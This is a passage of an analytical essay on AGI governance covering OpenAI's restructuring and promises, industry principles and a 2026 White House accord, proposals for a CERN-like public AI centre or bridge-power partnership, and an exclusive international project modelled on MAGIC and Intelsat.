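- In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Its profits had a cap of 100 times the initial investment, and it got no seat on the non-profit's board.
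- In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company with no cap on profits.
- In October 2025 OpenAI agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a for-profit public benefit corporation, the OpenAI Group.
- Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion.

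The best argument for what OpenAI did is that its original $1 billion looks small beside these sums. If its founders were right that a laboratory has to be at the forefront to have any influence, a charity funded by donations would have fallen behind and its promises would have stopped mattering. Altman makes a similar case for the company's present spending. He says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in "universal prosperity", which requires cheap AI for everyone.

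This weakened safeguards that OpenAI itself had advertised. *Planning for AGI and beyond* named two features of OpenAI's structure that were meant to keep its incentives right. One, the Charter's promise to a rival, is now in doubt. The other, a cap on investors' returns, has gone. It was supposed to remove the temptation to make unlimited money by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

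A public benefit corporation must consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders, and report on them every year. But its board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report. At OpenAI, almost the same people sit on the boards of the company and the non-profit Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the first year under the new structure, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also serve the company. One is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent.

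The criticism of the timing may be too harsh, since Christiano is a serious appointment and OpenAI did meet the deadline. The complaint about the overlap is stronger, because if the Charter's promise ever applied, directors with duties to the company's investors would have to decide whether the company should stop competing.

OpenAI also rewrote the mission statement in its tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counts six changes. The 2023 statement committed the company to AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from the need for financial return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the filing for 2024 kept only one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The scholar writing in Mint considers the loss of "safely" a significant shift. But the remaining sentence is nearly identical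 to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which has a separate section on safety, so the filing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The removal of the words about financial return, however, matches a change that certainly happened.

The Indian Express's *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* reports that Musk has taken OpenAI to court, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and that Altman published the five principles shortly before the trial. Musk is a founder of OpenAI who now has a rival AI company, so he isn't a disinterested critic. But his case illustrates a general problem with public promises, which is that the public has no contract with the company. Usually only an attorney general, a donor or a former partner has much hope of getting a court to hear a claim.

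### Principles for the whole industry

Other promises of the period applied to many developers at once. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference the Future of Life Institute held in California in January 2017. Two of the 23 principles bear directly on cooperation. Under "race avoidance", teams developing AI should actively cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Under "common good", people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

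OpenAI's promise to help a rival, published the following year, can be read as an attempt to make the race-avoidance principle specific. The principle doesn't define what cooperation involves or who should check that it is happening. A laboratory could believe it was following the principle just because it attended the same safety conferences as its competitors.

Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles because he thought they required far too little transparency. One principle required an explanation when an AI system causes harm, and another required explanations of judicial decisions made by AI. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) asked for the same openness about purposes and methods as the 2016 petition. He argued that many of an advanced system's actions would be too complex or subtle for people to notice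 unaided.

His complaint about the other principles follows from this. Under these principles, AI should conform with human values and prosperity should be shared. But people have conflicting interests and disagree about values, so somebody has to decide whose values count. Shared prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. If the public can't see what the systems are doing, it has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably. The same objection applies to the Charter, where OpenAI decides what "value-aligned" means.

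Hibbard answered the standard objection, that transparency would teach bad actors how to build dangerous AI, by citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a respectable company hid its cheating in secret software. He thought governments could find the bad actors anyway, because large AI systems need a lot of processors, electricity and data. Goertzel and Pitt had been much more pessimistic about detection. Hibbard also cited Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who estimated that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. That estimate was reassuring in 2017, but a year's lead matters a great deal to laboratories that expect AGI within two or three years. Whether withholding research is safer remains disputed.

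The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, asked even less of its members. Its *Tenets* commit them to open research and dialogue on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI. A company could honour this while keeping its code, weights and training data secret. Members also "strive" for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. They oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights, but the tenets include no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken one.

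### Letting the world buy shares

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes sharing ownership around the world rather than asking a company to promise that it will serve humanity. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by government, and people and institutions from any country could buy shares. Bostrom doesn't claim that this arrangement is ideal, but he thinks it compares well with a national project or a new international body, partly because company law, stock markets and property rights already exist, and there may not be time to create much else if AGI arrives soon.

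If a country's pension funds own part of the leading company, its government also has less reason to sabotage the company or start a rival project. But the shares are only worth having if the host government still respects foreign owners' rights once the company has AGI, when that government would be most tempted to violate them.

OpenAI has already moved partway towards worldwide ownership. SoftBank's investment gives Japanese shareholders an indirect stake, and a stock market listing would open ownership to many more people. But the poorest half of the world has little or nothing to invest. MacAskill's plan deals with this by giving equity to countries instead of selling it. Shareholders would also vote in proportion to the shares they own, so worldwide ownership might spread the profits while leaving a few large funds in control.

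### Standards, cartels and the White House accord

In 2026 the leading companies began to discuss promises that outsiders could check. Hassabis started this in July with an essay proposing an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers. The new body would test the most capable models before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that he wanted the government to oversee it, the industry to pay for it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to staff it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, he expected it to be expensive because it would have to attract top engineers and run large-scale tests.

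OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development on 12 September, as The Information first reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed body.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, publicly called the plan "a wolf in sheep's clothing, a cartel by another name". He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he doesn't want the dominant companies to write the rules for their smaller competitors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports a similar reaction from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson suspects that companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from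 competition law at the same time want barriers that protect their position.

The strength of this objection depends on the design. If every developer had to pass costly tests, the biggest companies could afford them most easily. OpenAI also supports a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require outside audits only of the top laboratories, which seems unlikely to keep start-ups out. Government oversight would help too. But the companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, reportedly planned by 28 September to set up their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Gomez's complaint is harder to answer without the government's involvement. The new body does not appear to have started work by early December.

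The companies disagree about whether the law lets them cooperate. Amodei asked the US government to mediate between laboratories or at least make cooperation possible, for example through antitrust waivers. Some legal experts share his concern, because a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, doesn't expect to need a waiver. He points out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information for safety reasons, and the Obama administration confirmed that companies can exchange information about cyber threats.

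They may both be right, because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Lehane's examples cover warnings about dangerous behaviour and probably common tests, but not an agreement between competitors to train less capable models. The Charter's promise might be the hardest case, since OpenAI would be agreeing with a major competitor to stop competing. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law, but in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it would be difficult to pass anything on AI in the near term.

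Cohere did join a broader agreement in November, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten AI companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, alongside six governments. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Cohere was apparently willing to accept common rules when states and smaller developers were involved. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

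Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

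The accord could still acquire some legal force. The White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Courts and regulators might also give it legal force without a new law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If most large developers have external auditors, a developer without one will find it harder to argue after an accident that it took proper care.

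On 3 December the companies met administration officials and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which they can't do for the Charter's promise to help a rival. But the company will choose and pay the auditor, and it hasn't promised to stop training a model if the auditor finds something wrong.

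## The case for a public research centre modelled on CERN

Governments would depend less on companies' promises if they owned the computers and employed the researchers themselves. The usual model is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators near Geneva. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called for a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

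### What the proposals borrow from CERN

CERN lets European countries do physics that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, its member states pooled money and expertise to build accelerators and detectors. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* adds that no single European country could rival the United States or the Soviet Union in science after the Second World War, so twelve countries joined under a binding treaty.

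Pooled funding and shared equipment suit AI quite well, because frontier models need enormous computing clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests countries could split the cost of building and running such a cluster, and possibly the cost of factories for the next generation of chips.

CERN's practice of open publication is a worse fit for AI. A trained AI model is valuable, and possibly dangerous, as soon as somebody copies it, whereas stolen measurements from a particle accelerator are of little use, and no company has built a bigger accelerator to sell the results. Anyone who wants a CERN for AI therefore has to decide how much of CERN's openness to give up.

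CERN was also slow to set up. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, traces the project to December 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory. Eleven countries signed a first agreement a little over two years later, and it took almost four and a half years for all twelve founders to ratify the treaty.

People who ask for a CERN for AI often have different institutions in mind. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts. RAND proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a method businesses use to judge whether a market is worth entering. The forces are existing competitors, possible newcomers, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.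 RAND thinks this can help identify which concept might deliver the most value and what would make each one difficult to coordinate and build.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes four possible aims for a centre: providing computing for any large AI project, training frontier models, working on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and studying how to understand and control AI systems. A centre for frontier models would compete with some of the richest companies in the world and buy its chips from a supplier with many other customers. A centre for safety research would have fewer competitors, so public money could probably make a difference more easily there.

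Even a safety centre would need AI companies' cooperation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, but would rely on agreements with developers for access to advanced models. If a developer refused, the centre would have to study weaker models or train its own. The paper also considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to advanced AI, but questions whether this would help underserved communities as much as other development programmes would.

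### A European network and LAION's petition

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes Marcus's call alongside two open letters, one for CLAIRE (the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe) and one for ELLIS (the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems). All three responded to the same problem, that the EU ran large scientific collaborations well but had had little success doing so in AI.

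Marcus wanted a project on CERN's scale, with scientists from many disciplines, substantial funding for basic research and results shared around the world. CLAIRE would instead join laboratories in a confederation. Countries would probably agree to this more easily, since none would lose its best researchers to a central site abroad, but a confederation would not by itself give its members more computing power.

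In LAION's petition of March 2023, Schuhmann and colleagues' main request was that the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries build a 100,000-chip computing facility together. Researchers everywhere could use it to study and improve models like GPT-4. Small companies could adapt open models to their own needs and keep control of the weights and their data, so that they, like universities and governments, would not have to rely on a few large corporations.

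The facility would also contain safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those used for biological research. Internationally known experts would do the high-risk work there, study developments that most scientists expected to cause serious harm, and design countermeasures in time.

Although a biologist can publish a paper about a virus while keeping the virus in the laboratory, publishing a dangerous model's weights releases the model itself. Schuhmann and colleagues want both open models and public safety results, but their plan has no rule for a model that is too dangerous to release.

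openPetition marks the petition as never handed in, although its timeline also lists a submission date of 1 June 2023.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has worked out a European version in much more detail. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The follow-up sets out what the institution would do and who would run it.

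Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) begin their case in *Building CERN for AI* with a lack of trust in AI. They report that European businesses trail American ones in adopting AI by 40% to 70%, and they think hospitals and manufacturers would use it more if they could rely on it. The centre would aim to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. "General-purpose" means a system can handle many kinds of task without special retraining, a lower bar than AGI. But the centre should be able "one day" to push forward the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems.

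The centre would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on foundational research, so that quick applications couldn't crowd it out. Foundational research here includes tools for understanding what happens inside a neural network and designs that put provable limits on what a system can output. The centre would spend the rest on scaling up promising methods, applying them to neglected social problems and improving hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues want ambitious programmes and would be satisfied if only about one in ten met its goal.

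Despite its name, the organisation would resemble ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet, more than CERN. An ARPA-style agency gives its programme directors a lot of freedom to fund outside teams and avoids hiring researchers full-time. Petropoulos and colleagues would use this approach for open work with universities and companies, and add in-house teams for work that needs tight security or close collaboration. This plan handles the conflict between openness and safety better than LAION's petition does, because the centre could decide who sees the work for each programme separately.

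The member countries would have ultimate control of the centre through a board of their representatives. Two independent boards of experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deploying systems. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The centre would be set up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that EU law already allows, which could avoid years of negotiation over a new treaty like CERN's.

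The proposed budget seems to fit the scale that the Centre for Future Generations had in mind. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at no more than five sites. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that buying and connecting about 5,000 of them costs €400 million. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, or about half of the three-year budget. The rest would have to cover electricity, salaries and everything else, and the chips would soon be outdated.

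### Why bridge powers might want their own models

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues extended the idea beyond Europe in their blueprint for bridge powers. One co-author is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible.

Proponents of a public centre argue that countries without frontier models have to choose between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy its data, cut off the service or hold back the best models. If the country limits its use of AI to stay independent, it may fall behind economically and militarily.

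Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison of the alternatives from one for middle powers in *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). Airbus, the aircraft maker that grew out of cooperation between European states, is in some ways a closer precedent than CERN because it has to sell a product against strong competitors, as would a partnership that licenses AI models.

The cheapest alternative would be to download somebody else's open-weight model, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many commercial uses. They give four reasons why it isn't enough for a country:

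- Licences can restrict how a government uses a model, especially for defence.
- As open models become dangerous enough to help build weapons, security agencies in the United States or China will probably press developers to stop releasing them.
- Training costs a great deal and serving an extra customer costs little, so a few companies may end up dominating the market.
- A country that always copies the leaders has to keep paying to catch up while its whole economy uses weaker systems. The gap could widen quickly if the best models start to do AI research.

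The second reason seems the strongest, because a country can keep running a model it has already downloaded but can't download next year's model if nobody publishes it. The economic reasons apply to the partnership too. If early leaders have such a large advantage, a public project that starts late will also struggle to catch up and will need subsidies for just as long.

Another objection is that the partnership would add one more frontier developer when the urgent task is to control the existing ones. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* recommends pushing instead for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, uses "CERN for AI" differently in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, to mean a merger of frontier efforts into a single secure project. He thinks people should explore such a merger more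 seriously.

### Computers, money and people

The financial case for a partnership is that training a model costs the same whether one country or twenty will use it, so countries that share a training run can each pay a fraction of what it would cost them alone. The cost of using the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

They would start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The United States has almost 14 times as many H100 equivalents as the rest of the G7, which has 79,000. China has 231,000. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 GB200s at the beginning of 2025, each chip more powerful than an H100. One such cluster would have more computing power than Canada, France, Germany,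 Italy, Japan and Britain combined.

The figure of 79,000 excludes planned machines and some possible members, including South Korea and India, although people from both countries helped write the blueprint. Abecassis and colleagues expected the EU's five "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres, to have more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Together, the five would provide over six times the present total if they all opened on time and their owners agreed to use them for a joint project.

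Abecassis and colleagues estimated what the partnership would have to spend by extending past trends. They assumed that the cost of a leading training run would grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, and the cost of a leading cluster by a factor of 1.9.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
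| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Adding the two columns would count some of the hardware twice, because the cost of a training run includes a share of the cost of the machines. Neither column is an annual budget, since a leading company may train several models a year and also pays for experiments that fail. The training costs also exclude researchers' salaries.

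Abecassis and colleagues warn that these figures are unreliable, and they may well be too low. In 2024, Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the figure in the table. If he was right and costs keep rising at the same rate, a leading run in 2028 would cost roughly $29–58 billion.

The figures for researchers are much better. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to use good salaries, large computers and a responsible project to "call home" many of those who left. They point out that Meta had plenty of chips and data but apparently struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

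The count of 87 shows that the United States relies heavily on foreign talent, but not that the talent would move. It includes people who moved to California decades ago and have no plans to leave, and it doesn't show how many of the 87 work abroad now. Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model today, because they favour older researchers and because companies now publish less.

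### Whether the plan is still feasible

Company spending has grown a lot since the blueprint came out. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the price of the blueprint's 2028 cluster in about ten days. The Centre for Future Generations' three-year budget is roughly a twentieth of their planned spending for 2026.

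This comparison is a bit unfair, because much of the companies' money pays for serving customers and for ordinary cloud computing. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the partnership needs to match the companies' spending. They want it to spend less on scale and more on new methods, particularly for reasoning and trustworthiness. Their examples are DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. Both were still behind, so they are better evidence that the partnership could stay close behind the leaders than that it could catch up.

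The claim that bridge powers could afford one very large training run still seems right. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's existing commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, which is about the cost of the 2028 cluster. Bridge powers are much less likely to be able to stay at the frontier, because they would have to pay for several runs a year and replace their clusters when the leaders did.

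If a treaty for a partnership proposed in November 2025 took as long as CERN's, it would come into force in 2030. If the trend in the blueprint continued, a leading training run would by then cost about 50 times as much as when negotiations began. The partnership could start sooner by renting computers. Abecassis and colleagues allow for this at first, but they warn that relying on foreign providers for long would leave the partnership vulnerable.

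The partnership also has to make scattered computers work together. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, see promise in distributed training, which spreads the training of one model over several sites. They want European governments to approve sites in advance, speed up permits and grid connections, and make it easier to link data centres to the main fibre networks. Until governments do this, the total number of chips across countries will overstate what the partnership can use for one model. Abecassis and colleagues expect computers at a single site to keep some performance advantage.

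An even bigger problem for their promise of sovereignty is that the chips come from American companies. They acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to this hardware, and that ending the dependence would require a separate investment in making chips. A partnership could protect its members if an American company withdrew a model, but not for long if the American government stopped the sale of new chips.

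Abecassis and colleagues reply that the investment would be useful even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because its members would still have better data, more computing power and more people who understood advanced AI. This is a good reason to spend some of the money, but it supports a smaller project than the one they propose.

### What European governments have funded

Juijn and colleagues report that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN. So far, EU programmes have mostly provided computing power and help for scientists who want to use AI.

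The EU's "AI factories" give start-ups and academic researchers access to supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues put the maximum computing investment in each factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 GB200 chips. They consider the factories too small and scattered to develop frontier AI, and say the programme lacks a targeted research strategy and an oversight system designed for increasingly autonomous AI.

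Each of the gigafactories would have as many chips as LAION asked for in 2023. But LAION also wanted a public institution that trained open models under democratic supervision. A gigafactory with that many chips could train a frontier model, or it could rent them to hundreds of companies for ordinary business uses.

The Commission's RAISE programme (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is meant to help scientists use AI in their research. The Commission's scientific advisers had recommended something similar, a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, and called it a "CERN for AI". Critics told Science|Business that this proposal was too narrow and too spread out, and had no concrete budget. When the Commission asked for comments on its strategy for AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations made a related complaint. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy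 for AI* attributed slow adoption to Europe's lack of trustworthy AI systems of its own, which a programme to help scientists use AI won't provide.

None of these programmes is a plan for building AGI. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (December 2025), the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe were still advising the Commission on how to prepare a strategy for a possible AGI era. The Centre has since moved closer to the blueprint. Its *AI Preparedness* recommends a jointly governed institution with frontier-scale computing power and links to other bridge powers. This recommendation is one of twenty policies the Centre thinks would be useful across several possible futures, including one in which AI progress slows down.

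## The case for a single international project with the sole right to build AGI

A European research centre or a partnership of bridge powers would not stop American and Chinese companies from continuing their own work. If the danger is that somebody will train a system nobody can control, adding a careful project doesn't remove it, because careless projects could still train one. Some authors therefore want governments to set up a single project and forbid everyone else to do the same work.

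*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a single international AGI project to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals from 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Why pooling might not be enough

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing an advanced AI system only after a company has trained it, as many oversight proposals suggest, could be too late because the system might gain abilities quickly during training. Overseers would have to monitor the training as it happened and be able to stop it. Their MAGIC paper proposes treating AI like biological weapons, which governments restrict without waiting for somebody to engineer one.

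Inspectors could work in ten laboratories, so inspection alone doesn't require limiting training to one institution. The better argument for exclusivity is that safer designs will probably be slower or less capable (a "safety tax"), so the market will favour less safe systems for as long as companies may sell them. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same consortium, relies on a worldwide limit on computing power to solve this. With its rivals held back, the consortium could study how to control powerful systems without having to race.

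A partial ban would not delay development for long, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Others could likewise catch up with a joint project that paused while it was ahead.

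MacAskill makes a more modest case in his plan for Forethought, arguing that even a short monopoly on AGI would be worthwhile because the developers could pause for a few months at a time while AI was rapidly improving AI. They could also more easily protect the model weights and rule out dangerous uses. Critics dispute whether a monopoly would reduce racing or mostly concentrate power.

### How MAGIC would work

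The consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 has four defining properties. It is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The project's exclusivity depends on a global moratorium. Countries that signed would outlaw training runs above a set amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. In a more detailed version with two limits, national authorities would monitor and audit runs above the lower limit and prohibit runs above the higher one by default.

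Cloud-computing companies would enforce the moratorium at first, because they already track how much computing their customers use. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of chips, designs and chip-making equipment to countries that hadn't signed or didn't comply. The task looked manageable in 2023, when the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

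The authors admit that a limit on computing works only while computing remains a good guide to ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that, because algorithms improve, developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. MAGIC's members would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller runs are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues conclude that a ban must also cover some research on algorithms.

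To make safety the priority, MAGIC would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to match their abilities using designs that people can understand and limit. It would slowly make the new models more capable if it could prove them safe, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The wait might be very long, given Goertzel and Pitt's reasons for doubting that anyone can prove an AGI friendly. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs have little empirical support so far. They also point out that success could be dangerous, because a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger.

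Security would therefore be extreme. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their lives outside work. Staff would risk prison for revealing secrets and couldn't work on similar projects after leaving. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

As evidence that such secrecy is possible, the paper mentions the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. This is a poor example because the project kept its secret much better from the public than from its main rival, the Soviet Union. It had several Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

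MAGIC would be collective, meaning that any country could join and share the benefits. It would probably begin with narrow systems for science, such as successors to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Members could all use a discovery at almost no extra cost. General systems that automate a large part of the economy would come later, and their profits would be much harder to share. The paper calls for an "equitable" distribution without defining one. Wide participation also makes secrets harder to keep, as the paper acknowledges, so most countries would join the moratorium without access to the most advanced research.

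Outside MAGIC, companies could continue to build narrow AI for purposes such as medical imaging and fraud detection. A September 2023 opinion piece in TIME compares this to biology, where governments ban research on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to special laboratories but leave most drug research to ordinary regulators. However, a limit on computing power would apply to a very large narrow model but not to a small general one.

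Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the politics and the legal details, but they imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty. The TIME article called for the United States and Britain to take the lead after an AI summit that November. Neither text explains how members would vote or who would decide that a model was safe enough to expand, and a government would probably want to know both before it gave up its own AI industry.

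### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar looked to the 1960s for a way to divide control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared a technology it could have developed alone.

The Americans led in communications satellites but were losing the wider space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. One answer was a global satellite network, which would spread American influence in developing countries and help keep them from communism. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network. But most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations, so the government expected the company to neglect poorer countries.

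In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to work with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members invested in Intelsat and paid to use its satellites. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop it.

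The founders moved quickly because there were few of them. The United States feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to ask for one vote each, so it kept the United Nations out of the talks. It also promised to renegotiate the arrangements later, when the Europeans expected to have a stronger position.

Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For a few subjects, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. The members made most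 decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT over the following years and made it easier to set up separate regional systems. Intelsat then lost business to domestic and regional satellites, and finally to fibre-optic cables. The United States had less reason to support it once the Cold War was over, and its members privatised it in 2001.

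MacAskill and Hadshar see Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. It is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control, and that it can agree to do so within two years. It is weaker evidence that a ban on rivals would work. The interim agreements forbade regional systems, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade, but hardly anyone else could have built a competitor. The Europeans considered building one and realised they didn't have the technology. The American government also controlled the rockets, whereas private companies own almost all the chips used for AI.

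Forethought acknowledges this difference and adds that AGI would matter far more to armed forces. It also notes that the United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites but depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips. The allies could so ask for more this time, though doing so might make the talks take longer.

The promise to renegotiate may be harder to repeat with AGI. The United States accepted less influence later because it cared most about the early decisions and expected its lead to shrink, but AGI might make its lead grow. Under MacAskill's plan, the temporary rules could last until five years after AGI, and by then the United States might see no reason to give up any influence.

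### Intelsat for AGI

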